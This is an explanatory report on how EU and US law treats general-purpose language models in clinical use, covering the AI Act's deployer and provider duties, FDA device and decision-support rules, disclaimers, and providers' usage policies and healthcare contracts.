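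It is uncertain how much protection human oversight gives. Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, cites a systematic review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone, and the shortfall was greatest in decision tasks. A clinician's presence is therefore not a dependable safeguard when a system fails outside its intended purpose, and protection also depends on how the oversight is designed.

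Deployers also have duties under Article 26. A hospital must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff use a high-risk system according to its instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant to the system's intended purpose. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend use. The Act exempts only personal, non-professional use, so a neurologist in private practice has these duties too.

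This gives the instructions legal force over the hospital, which device law alone does not clearly do. It also makes vague instructions a compliance problem for the hospital, which can't easily ensure that staff stay within a purpose the manufacturer has described as "supporting clinicians".

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. For a general assistant in a clinic, the most relevant duty may be the one in Article 4. As amended in July 2026, the article requires deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of the context of use and the people affected. It does not require them to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. A practice whose doctors use a chatbot for differential diagnosis would have to take some steps to train them, although the Act does not prescribe a course or a test.

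### What the maker of the model owes

A manufacturer that builds on someone else's model needs to know where that model fails. American regulators have so far only suggested a voluntary confidential file. The AI Act creates several obligations that differ in scope.

Article 53 and Annex XII already apply. The provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that intend to build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include:

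- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into
- the provider's acceptable use policy
- the architecture, number of parameters, and format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- information on the data for training, testing and validation, where applicable, including their type and origin.

The list in Annex XII mostly covers integrating a model into software. It does not include medical test results or error rates by type of patient, so a manufacturer could receive everything on it and still have to find out for itself how the model handles drug doses in kidney failure. Article 53 also protects trade secrets and exempts many open-source models from this documentation duty.

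Under Article 25, anyone who modifies the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of a high-risk provider. The article explicitly names general-purpose systems, so it covers products that were not medical devices to begin with, which Article 16 of the device regulation does not. It is less clear when a hospital would be modifying a system's purpose. A doctor who asks a chatbot a single question probably isn't. A hospital would find it harder to argue that it had not modified the purpose if it installed a general assistant on its wards, configured it to rank diagnoses and issued a protocol for its use.

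The European Union rewrote parts of this article in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026. The company that first supplied the system must cooperate closely with the new provider. Where relevant, it must hand over technical documentation, give access for testing and disclose the system's "known limitations and failure modes". However, the original company has no duty to cooperate or hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

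A usage policy can have a legal effect in Europe beyond the contract. A provider that clearly rules out high-risk uses may not have to tell a medical developer what it knows about the system's failures. This is understandable, since the provider has refused the use. But developers who go ahead anyway, and their patients, then have the least information.

The exception does not extend to paragraph 4 of the same article, which covers suppliers of models and components as well as of complete systems. The manufacturer of a high-risk system and its supplier must have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and help the manufacturer needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how this requirement will work when a small manufacturer downloads an open model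 from a developer that has never heard of the manufacturer. The July amendment also made breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Dates and overlaps

The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties. It refers to delays in standards and in setting up national authorities, which threatened to raise the cost of compliance. For a clinical tool, these are the dates that matter:

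| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty, in softer form since July 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act and start of enforcement for the rules already in force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can replace duties under the Act |
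| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices, including Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26 |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Products on the market before August 2028 are largely exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a manufacturer can keep selling an unchanged product. A tool built on a language model may not stay exempt for long, because the provider can retire the underlying model. Whether a replacement model counts as a significant design change will probably depend on the product, and manufacturers have good reason to settle the question early.

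The Commission may also limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for particular high-risk systems where device law already gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. These articles include the rules on instructions and human oversight, but not Article 26, which covers deployers' duties, or Article 53. Separate guidelines on combining the two sets of paperwork are due by 1 August 2027.

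Medical devices remain in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so the high-risk requirements apply to them directly. The July amendment moved only machinery to Section B, where the requirements apply through the sector's own legislation. The Commission has separately proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation.

The technical standards are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and instead points providers to a code of practice, which does not carry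 the presumption of compliance. A manufacturer writing its instructions today has no agreed standard for how much detail will satisfy Article 13.

### Can a general model have one purpose?

Both regulations assume that a manufacturer can state what its product is for and then manage the risks of that use. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue that language models undermine this assumption, even those adapted to medicine. They call the normal procedure "forward-walking", because it goes from a stated purpose to estimating, reducing and monitoring risks.

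Their example is an imaginary tool for general practitioners. The doctor uploads a patient's records and chest X-ray and asks for possible diagnoses. The manufacturer intends the tool to help with referrals for suspected lung cancer in patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms. This intended purpose excludes emergency care and follow-up decisions, such as whether to order a CT scan.

A problem arises when another doctor asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess, and its answer distinguishes between cancer, an abscess and empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. Onitiu and colleagues conclude that the tool now has a different intended use, covering patients with any lung disease. On this view, the purpose can't be a fixed starting point because users change it with every prompt.

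They also argue that the manufacturer can't estimate the risks properly. Suppose the model adds symptoms that are not in the patient's notes. Device manufacturers normally combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity, but the likelihood is hard to estimate when the model can invent something about any lung disease. If the manufacturer uses severity alone, it may treat every invention as the worst case, which makes the whole product look unacceptable, or it may rank inventions as minor and accept errors it can't predict.

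Further training solves only part of this problem. Human reviewers can penalise plainly false statements, but an invented symptom may be consistent with pneumonia, and a reviewer would have to check the notes to find out that this patient doesn't have that symptom.

The last difficulty is monitoring. The paper cites criticism that surveillance under the regulation focuses on malfunctions and serious injuries instead of continuing performance. A malfunction may be hard to define for a language model, since the same computation produces both right and wrong answers.

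The best reply starts from Article 2(12), which defines the intended purpose by the data the manufacturer supplies, so a doctor's prompt can't change it. The question about an abscess is use outside that purpose. It is also foreseeable misuse, because the manufacturer can easily anticipate it, and the manufacturer already has to assess and control such misuse. With a general model, the manufacturer has many more misuses to address, but the intended purpose does not change.

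The manufacturer can also shorten that list by changing the tool's design. It could replace the free-text box with fields for age, symptoms and an X-ray, and have the tool return only a recommendation on referral with its reasons. Freyer and colleagues review a proposal by Gilbert and colleagues that developers clearly define the model's purpose and limitations and restrict its output to match. They add that a narrow set of tasks makes suitable performance measures easier to find. This partly answers the point about likelihood. A manufacturer that fixes the task and the patients can run the tool on a large sample of real referrals, check each answer against the notes and count the made-up statements. The count would have a margin of error, like any estimate of a diagnostic test's accuracy.

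Using a model does not normally change its stored parameters, though the model can adapt to what a doctor types during a conversation. This weakens the paper's further claim that a tool might learn new diseases after it goes on sale. The model changes when a company retrains or replaces it, and a manufacturer can control that if its supplier cooperates.

The more the manufacturer restricts the questions and answers, the less useful the model becomes, and a doctor who finds the referral tool too rigid can switch to a general chatbot. If the manufacturer keeps the free-text box, it needs some reliable way to detect questions about abscesses, so the model's general capabilities remain a practical problem. Annex I of the device regulation also requires software to be designed for repeatability in line with its intended use. A manufacturer whose tool gives different answers to the same question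 would have to make the output more consistent or show that the variation is harmless.

Onitiu and colleagues propose "backward-walking" as a solution. The developer starts with what the model can do in a language task such as answering questions, then works out which questions are suitable, how users need to phrase them, and which clinical need the answers would meet. It records the remaining risks for each use and plans to monitor them, in real time if possible. The developer derives the intended purpose from this work. Onitiu and colleagues present the approach as a complement to the existing framework, so they disagree with the reply less than it first appears. Both end with a specific purpose and evidence for it. Starting from capabilities seems a sensible way to develop a product, as long as the company doesn't then claim every use the model handles tolerably well.

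They also acknowledge that a manufacturer can't do this alone. An open-source model inside a device would often count as "software of unknown provenance", a term from the international standard for medical software. The manufacturer has to analyse such components, and needs information from the model's developer to do so. Annex XII covers some of this information, and the written agreements under Article 25 should improve access to it from 2028.

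Prof. Valmed, a decision-support tool for clinicians that runs on a language model, received European certification as a class IIb device in 2025. Class IIb is for software whose information could lead to decisions that cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, so a notified body had to assess the manufacturer's case. Using a language model therefore does not in itself prevent certification, even for fairly high-risk advice.

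Prof. Valmed also relies on a restricted set of sources, which is a different design measure from a fixed form. This makes the answers easier to check but does not by itself limit what doctors can ask, and a model can still misread a sound guideline or apply it to the wrong patient. A hospital considering such a tool would still need to compare the purpose stated in the instructions with the questions its doctors ask.

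## When a general-purpose model counts as a medical device

In the United States, a hospital comparing a tool's stated purpose with its doctors' questions may find that the tool has no stated medical purpose. General-purpose models commonly come with a disclaimer against using them for clinical decisions, as Anil and colleagues note, although the public increasingly uses them this way. If that disclaimer were enough to keep a model outside device law, none of the FDA's rules on labelling, testing or contraindications would apply to it.

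### The argument from the disclaimer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the general public in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and ask about test results or an upcoming appointment. The announcement included the sentence "It is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." The legal argument behind such a disclaimer has three premises:

1. Software is a device only if its intended use is medical, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.
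2. The intent that counts is the objective intent of the people responsible for the product's labelling.
3. Those people have stated that the model is not for diagnosis or treatment.

The argument that a disclaimer keeps a general-purpose model from being a medical device has sound premises, but its conclusion doesn't follow from them. The test for intended use is objective, so a disclaimer is only one piece of evidence, alongside the company's other statements, the product's design and its distribution.

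A company's other statements can contradict its disclaimer. OpenAI promotes ChatGPT Health for understanding test results and preparing for appointments, uses that stop short of diagnosis. OpenAI would have more trouble arguing that the clinician edition is not meant for diagnosis, because it lists "reasoning through differentials" among that edition's common uses. Saying that the product only supports the clinician's judgment would not help much, because the legal definition covers products for use in diagnosis, and FDA treats software that helps a professional reach a diagnosis as a device unless an exclusion applies.

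People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough to avoid the cost of a doctor's visit. In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an article for the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that if OpenAI leaves out safeguards against such questions, the omission is a deliberate design feature and therefore evidence of intended use.

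This is too broad as a general rule. A search engine also answers questions about coughs without safeguards, and a product can permit a use that its maker never designed it for. Features that a company adds for a medical purpose are stronger evidence of intent. For example, ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to a user's health records, which a general reference tool doesn't need to do. Medical testing could also count as evidence, since a company rarely pays physicians to review answers to questions it doesn't expect. But if FDA relied heavily on safety tests as proof of intent, companies would have a reason to do fewer of them.

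The circumstances of distribution also differ between products that run on similar models. OpenAI limits one edition to verified clinicians and sells another to hospitals. This is good evidence that OpenAI intends some clinical use, but weaker evidence that it intends the products for diagnosis, because clinicians also need help with letters and summaries.

FDA also considers each software function separately. A product can combine device and non-device functions, and the agency assesses the device functions for safety and effectiveness. A disclaimer that accurately describes an assistant's letter-writing therefore does not determine whether a function that ranks diagnoses is a device.

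The disclaimer argument is strongest when a provider does not promote its general assistant for medical use, and weakest when the provider offers clinicians an edition for diagnostic work.

### What a provider knows about its users

Providers know that people use their models for medical questions, and OpenAI has acknowledged this publicly. Under the intended-use rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, evidence of intent can include a company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose the company neither labels nor advertises it for.

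The same sentence contains a proviso that appears to protect model providers. FDA would not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use its device that way. The proviso dates from 2021. In its economic analysis of the rule, FDA said the wording clarified its existing interpretation and should reduce uncertainty for manufacturers.

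However, the proviso covers only a device that FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, or that is exempt from premarket notification. A general-purpose model that FDA has never reviewed is in none of these groups. The proviso also mentions only use by health care providers, not by patients who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms.

The limit fits the regulation's purpose. When FDA proposed the current text in 2020, it distinguished whether a product is a drug or device at all from whether a company intends a new use for one already on the market. The proviso covers only the second question. It lets a manufacturer of an authorised device learn that clinicians are using it off-label, beyond its labelling, without automatically breaking the law. Unlike a general assistant, such a device has already been reviewed by FDA for at least one purpose.

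The protection is limited even for authorised devices. The Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022) notes that FDA may still consider a company's knowledge together with other evidence. For instance, a firm that knew of an off-label use and trained its sales staff to encourage it could not rely on the proviso.

Knowledge of clinical use does not by itself turn every product outside the proviso into a device. Intent "may be shown" by such circumstances under the regulation, which does not specify how much weight they carry. A maker of kitchen scales would be unlikely to become a device manufacturer just by learning that a clinic weighs samples with one. A provider that knows about clinical use and also adds features for it is in a weaker position, because its knowledge helps to explain why it added them.

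### The model and the product

In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), prepared for an advisory committee meeting that November, FDA writes that general-purpose models, which it calls "foundation models", are generally not intended for use as a device. But if a manufacturer builds one into a product with a specific medical purpose, that product may be a device that FDA regulates. The document is for discussion and does not set policy.

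Fraser notes that Prof. Valmed, the tool with European certification, runs on ChatGPT. The medical purpose belongs to the tool, and its certification does not make ChatGPT a medical device in every other use.

This distinction helps a provider that sells access to a model through an API and makes no medical claims. It helps less when the provider builds the medical product itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT for Clinicians, because the same company is then responsible for the model, the product and the claims about both.

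FDA describes a spectrum with three groups of generative products:

- Some are probably not devices, such as tools for training clinicians or for a hospital's administration.
- Others may be devices that pose little risk, such as those that send health reminders to patients with chronic diseases. FDA may use enforcement discretion here, which means it chooses not to enforce device requirements.
- FDA focuses its oversight on riskier devices, including software that analyses a patient's information and gives a clinician a specific output or directive on diagnosis or treatment.

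A generative product may not stay in one group. FDA's example is an app that asks the user for a herb and a drug and reports whether the literature describes an interaction between them. FDA generally doesn't enforce device requirements against a conventional app of this kind. If a user enters St John's wort and the blood thinner warfarin, the conventional app finds the pair in its database and displays a summary of the reported interaction. It can't suggest a different herb, because its developers didn't write that function.

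With the same stated use, a generative version could respond in ways the maker never planned. It might correctly report the interaction and then direct the user to a different combination of herb and drug. FDA describes this as output beyond the intended use with "newly apparent device functions", because the app is now directing treatment. Or the app might wrongly report that no interaction is known. FDA says an app with this fault may still not meet the definition of a device, because its purpose is to provide known information. Harm alone does not make an app a device, even though the false reassurance could easily do more harm than the treatment suggestion.

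The example is also hard to judge legally, because intended use depends on what people intend, and one unexpected reply is poor evidence of that. If the app regularly recommends treatments and its maker knows this but adds no controls, the design becomes much better evidence. FDA describes the problem as one of "insufficiently controlled" generative models, but does not specify how often a product would have to go beyond its stated use to count as a device.

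Software intended only for paperwork can also produce new clinical information. FDA gives the example of a product that summarises a conversation between a clinician and a patient, where the model could add a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned.

If a generative product is a device, its maker may also find it harder to use the 510(k) route, because FDA thinks it likely that a generative device could raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from a non-generative device with the same intended use.

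### Clinical decision support that is not a device

A product for clinicians can have a plainly diagnostic purpose and still not be a device. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some clinical decision support, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's interpretation. Each software function must meet all four criteria:

- Image criterion: the software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
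- Information criterion: it displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines and studies.
- Recommendation criterion: it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Review criterion: it enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

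The form of the data can matter as much as its meaning. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyses them is outside the exclusion. An ordinary photograph becomes a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a phone picture of a rash would count if it were analysed this way.

ChatGPT Health could not qualify for this exclusion if it gave diagnostic advice, because the recommendation criterion covers only advice to professionals. FDA treats software that supports or gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, although it may not enforce device requirements for low-risk products. To avoid being classed as a device, a consumer product therefore has to rely on the claim that it has no medical purpose, while a clinician product can have a stated medical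 purpose if it meets the four criteria.

FDA gives its most detailed guidance on the review criterion. It recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the medical information the software needs, and how its developers built and tested the underlying method. The description should cover the data and any clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether they apply to the patient. The output should also help the clinician see what is known and unknown about the case, including missing inputs. A company may take another approach if it still allows independent review.

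### What changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. It issued a lightly corrected version of the new guidance on January 29. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that FDA had imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

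The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. FDA still interprets the recommendation criterion as covering lists of options, including ranked lists, but not a specific diagnosis or directive. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now exercises enforcement discretion, which means it does not intend to enforce device requirements even though the software may still legally be a device.

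FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of similar programs:

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment | Also analyses the patient's PET brain scans |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
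| Suggests one diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when others are highly improbable | Establishes a definitive diagnosis from medical images or waveforms |

FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes. This is a particular problem for a diagnostic model, because the model's output determines whether the clinician sees one possibility or several. If the model wrongly rates the alternatives as highly improbable, the clinician sees one diagnosis and may not think of the others. The conditions for enforcement discretion would then not be met when the clinician most needed a list.

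Software for time-critical decisions still does not qualify for the exclusion. FDA reasons that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for urgent advice, and that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. The January 29 version deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions on two pages to match the earlier update. The main text now covers urgency under the review criterion (Criterion 4), but many examples still say that urgent software fails "Criterion 3 or 4". Criterion 3 is the recommendation criterion, and failing either one is enough to lose the exclusion.

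The FDA commissioner presented the revisions in a video as a way to promote innovation in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without first asking for public comment. The guidance mentions AI only in passing, and none of its examples involves a language model.

### Three requests to the same model

Suppose a neurologist uses one model for three tasks in the same afternoon. The neurologist asks it to summarise a guideline on cognitive decline after stroke, to rank the likely diagnoses for a named patient, and to read that patient's chest X-ray. The criteria give a different result for each task:

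| Request | Data | Can the neurologist review the basis? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the guideline | Published text | Yes, if the reply identifies the guideline and its version | Excluded from the device definition |
| Rank diagnoses for the patient | Symptoms, history and test results in words | Perhaps, if the decision is not urgent | Uncertain |
| Read the X-ray | Medical image | This can't rescue a function that analyses an image | Not excluded |

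The guideline summary is the easiest to exclude from the device definition. FDA lists reference information about a disease among the functions that can qualify for exclusion, and the neurologist can check the summary against the guideline. The source still has to be visible. If the model produces the summary from its training alone and doesn't identify a version, the neurologist doesn't know which text to check. A summary could also omit an important exception, and FDA expects the information behind a recommendation to include everything material.

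Software that ranks diagnoses meets the image, information and recommendation criteria if its input is text and its output is a list. FDA's examples include software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The review criterion is harder to meet, as two of FDA's other examples show. One program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. FDA treats it as a device because clinicians can't see enough about the inputs, the datasets or the variables that influenced each recommendation. Another program ranks treatments for depression. FDA also treats it as a device, because its users can't read the full studies or find out which ones best match the patient.

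A provider of a general-purpose model would struggle to give that much detail. FDA acknowledged in 2024 that developers typically can't know everything in the huge datasets they use for generative models. The provider could reply that the neurologist doesn't need to understand the training data to review the model's answer. If the model cites a study or guideline for each possible diagnosis, the neurologist can check whether it fits the patient. This argument is reasonable for outpatient appointments, where the neurologist has time to look things up.

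But citations may support only the individual facts in the reply, without explaining why the model ranked vascular dementia above Alzheimer's disease. The model can also write a reason for the ranking, but it generates that reason like the rest of the text, so the reason may not describe what produced the ranking. It is unclear whether FDA would accept a plausible, checkable explanation as the "basis" for a recommendation, and whether a clinician chatbot counts as a medical device could depend on the answer.

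The exclusion no longer covers the ranking if the case is urgent. Suppose the patient's speech became slurred an hour ago and the neurologist asks whether this is another stroke. The FDA regards software that analyses patient information to detect a stroke and alert a clinician as a device, even if all the information is text. A free-text chatbot accepts both the outpatient question and the emergency one, so its provider can't restrict it to non-urgent uses just by describing those uses.

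A model that reads the X-ray fails the image criterion. Returning a ranked list of diagnoses doesn't change this, because FDA also treats software that lists possible diagnoses from an image as a device. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, radiology AI researcher Bill Lotter likewise said that the January changes do little for software that analyses images directly. They can help software that works from a radiologist's written findings, including software that drafts a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. The neurologist could therefore put the model's use in a different legal category by attaching the radiologist's report instead of the X-ray.

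A general assistant that loses the exclusion is not automatically a device, because it must still have a medical intended use. A general chatbot that can describe any photograph may be able to describe an X-ray, but FDA would still need evidence that the provider intended it for diagnosis. The disclaimer argument is therefore relevant again for general assistants, but it would be weak for a provider that advertised X-ray reading to clinicians.

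### Can instructions keep a model within the criteria?

A provider could try instructing the model to give only the kind of support that the law excludes from the definition of a medical device. Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested this in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (2025). Weissman described the work in an interview with Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

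The researchers wrote simulated cases in which a clinician enters medical information, asks for advice, and asks again as the patient's condition changes. They gave the cases to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. The instructions included one or several examples of replies that would count as non-device support under the FDA's guidance. Because the same input can produce different replies, they ran every combination five times and calculated how often the output met their criteria for device-like advice.

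Despite the examples, both models gave device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings, especially in time-critical cases. When the case suggested a cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which Weissman considers reasonable for a bystander. Both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, but these are tasks for a trained clinician.

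The study measured the models' output, so it does not establish that either model was legally a device. Its results matter for design. If instructions with worked examples don't keep a model to non-device support, a company that relies on them has not shown much control over what its product does. However, the researchers tested instructions rather than a finished product, and a manufacturer could add filters or limit the form of the reply. They also used the FDA guidance in force before 2026. Some single recommendations that would have counted as device-like under that guidance might now qualify for enforcement discretion, but replies to emergencies still would not.

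GPT-4 and Llama-3 are also several generations old. Newer models may follow such instructions much better, but finding out by how much would require repeating the experiment.

Weissman suggests that regulators could require better ways to constrain a model to its authorised use, or create a route for "generalized" decision support that isn't tied to specific indications. He thinks the general route might be easier than confining a language model to one indication, but says nobody yet knows how to ensure safety over such a broad range. He also questions two concepts that FDA relies on, the time-critical emergency and understanding the basis for a recommendation. The guidance doesn't clearly define either one, and researchers have done little to test them in practice.

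### FDA's two-axis framework

FDA returned to generative AI in a discussion paper of August 18, 2026, which is not guidance. The paper contains 26 questions, and FDA took comments on it until October 19. It does not address whether the ideas fit within FDA's existing legal powers. According to the FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the suggestions for premarket control appear to fit existing processes, but some ideas for monitoring products after sale may need new powers.

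The paper's framework for judging risk has two axes, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes in detail. The first axis is what the software does. At the first level, it gives information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score. At the next, it gives information that does, such as a pointed recommendation to seek emergency care. Beyond that, the software itself acts, first under a clinician's supervision and finally on its own. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

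Software that only provides information can therefore still be high-risk. Recommending hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low on the grid, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high. Among autonomous actions, prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed strep infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance, so a chatbot that tells a patient to change an insulin dose is no less directive if it adds "talk to your doctor". Patients may also be less able than clinicians to spot a mistake, so the same function can carry more risk in a consumer product. FDA would consider realistic conversations as a whole, because a chat can begin with general information and end up directing someone's care.

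The neurologist's ranked list would probably fall between a risk score and an instruction. If the model added "start treatment for the top diagnosis today", the output would be more directive, even if a caution followed. This framework is useful for deciding how much evidence a device needs, and it gives little weight to standard disclaimers at the end of a reply. But it is not FDA's answer to the argument from the disclaimer, because it ranks risk, and a product can be risky without meeting the definition of a device.

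According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the main gap is that FDA doesn't specify which generative functions are devices, which are not, and which would receive enforcement discretion. FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative functions now spreading through health care may lie outside the focus of its device oversight. FDA's discussion paper also doesn't explain how positions on the grid correspond to classes I, II and III, or how much testing each would require. For agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps themselves, FDA says only that some may be devices and others not.

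A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, but Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy partly through decisions on individual products, authorising the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress wrote them into law.

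## How model providers describe limits on medical use

Until the FDA decides which generative functions count as devices, most written limits on a general-purpose model come from its provider. A hospital that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare may have to read several documents to find them, and the sales pages don't always match the contract.

### Five kinds of document

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a provider's models, whatever their industry. Service terms add rules for particular products. A healthcare addendum is an extra contract for customers who handle patient data. A system card is like a model card but also covers the safeguards around the model, and a product page is advertising.

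| Document | Main readers | Does it bind the customer? | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | All customers, including developers | Yes, through the contract that includes it | Loss of access |
| Service terms | Customers of a particular product | Yes, through the same contract | Loss of access or a contract claim |
| Healthcare addendum | A hospital's lawyers and compliance staff | Yes | End of the agreement, or damages |
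| Model or system card | Developers and researchers | Usually not, unless a licence repeats its limits | Usually nothing |
| Product page | Buyers and clinicians | No | Nothing for the customer, though the provider may have to answer for a misleading claim |

OpenAI's *Business terms*, a contract the company has used for organisations, incorporate the service terms and usage policies by reference, so a customer can accept both without signing either. Individuals accept separate terms of use, according to the index of legal documents on OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page. In a hospital workspace, the hospital agreed to the terms, so a neurologist there may never have seen the rules.

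### Where the "out-of-scope" field comes from

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The intended-use section of their template covers a model's main uses, main users and out-of-scope uses. They compared the out-of-scope entry to the warnings on food and toys. In a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, they wrote that the model was unsuitable for judging emotion because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only how the faces looked.

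The warning for the smile detector is useful because the model does one thing, and its developers could guess how else people might use it. The developer of a large language model can't guess its other uses as easily. It can list a few serious examples or exclude clinical use altogether, but a clinician can't learn from either which cases the model handles badly.

Model cards fit medical devices better than general-purpose models, because a device's manufacturer has already stated its indications for use. FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes an example model card and an example 510(k) summary that contains a model card.

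### OpenAI's rule on advice that needs a licence

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a single set of usage policies for all its products. The policies prohibited providing "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Rumours spread that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* quotes OpenAI's November 3 reply that this was not a new change to its terms and that "Model behavior remains unchanged." A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* with a print date of October 3 already has the same wording, so the rule seems to be older than the announcement.

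In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson interpreted the revisions as an attempt to limit liability and noted that users could still ask for medical advice. The rule therefore restricted what customers did with the model's answers but didn't stop the model from answering. It was also hard to apply because it didn't make clear who "provides" the advice when a person asks a chatbot about their own symptoms.

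The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20 and is narrower. It prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The prohibition still covers a company that sells a symptom checker. A neurologist who asks ChatGPT about a patient is not building or offering a tool. Even under the old wording, the neurologist would have counted as the licensed professional.

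OpenAI also removed the legal and medical examples and added a ban on stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials. The cardiologist persona in the Health Tracker app would likely conflict with that ban. The changelog entry for this version mentions requirements for high-stakes uses but not the rewritten rule on licensed advice, so a customer who read only the changelog could have missed the new rule.

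Another rule in the policy does apply to clinicians, and it prohibits customers from automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. For example, ChatGPT may draft an order for a blood thinner if the neurologist checks it before signing, but software may not send the draft straight to the pharmacy. OpenAI does not specify how careful the review must be, so a doctor who signs forty drafts at the end of a clinic might technically have reviewed them all.

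OpenAI can also grant a partner an exception for a specific use under specific conditions, which is the closest the policy comes to an indication for use. The policy does not provide for publishing these exceptions, so a clinician at another hospital would not see them.

### The healthcare contract and the service terms

The November 2024 version of OpenAI's healthcare addendum leaves customers much of the work of finding out where the model is reliable, requiring them to test the service for accuracy in their own uses. Only trained people with the necessary licences may use the service for healthcare activities, which expressly include the practice of medicine. Customers that pass the output to another healthcare organisation must disclose the output's limitations.

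The addendum does not specify how many cases to test or how accurate the results must be. One hospital could check 20 discharge letters and another could run 1,000 past diagnoses through the model, and both could argue they had complied.

OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for any diagnosis or course of treatment, and states that the service is not a substitute for trained clinicians. Customers are not meant to use the service "in a manner that constitutes a medical device". A hospital has to understand device law to apply this restriction, and the FDA has left unclear when a generative model counts as a medical device.

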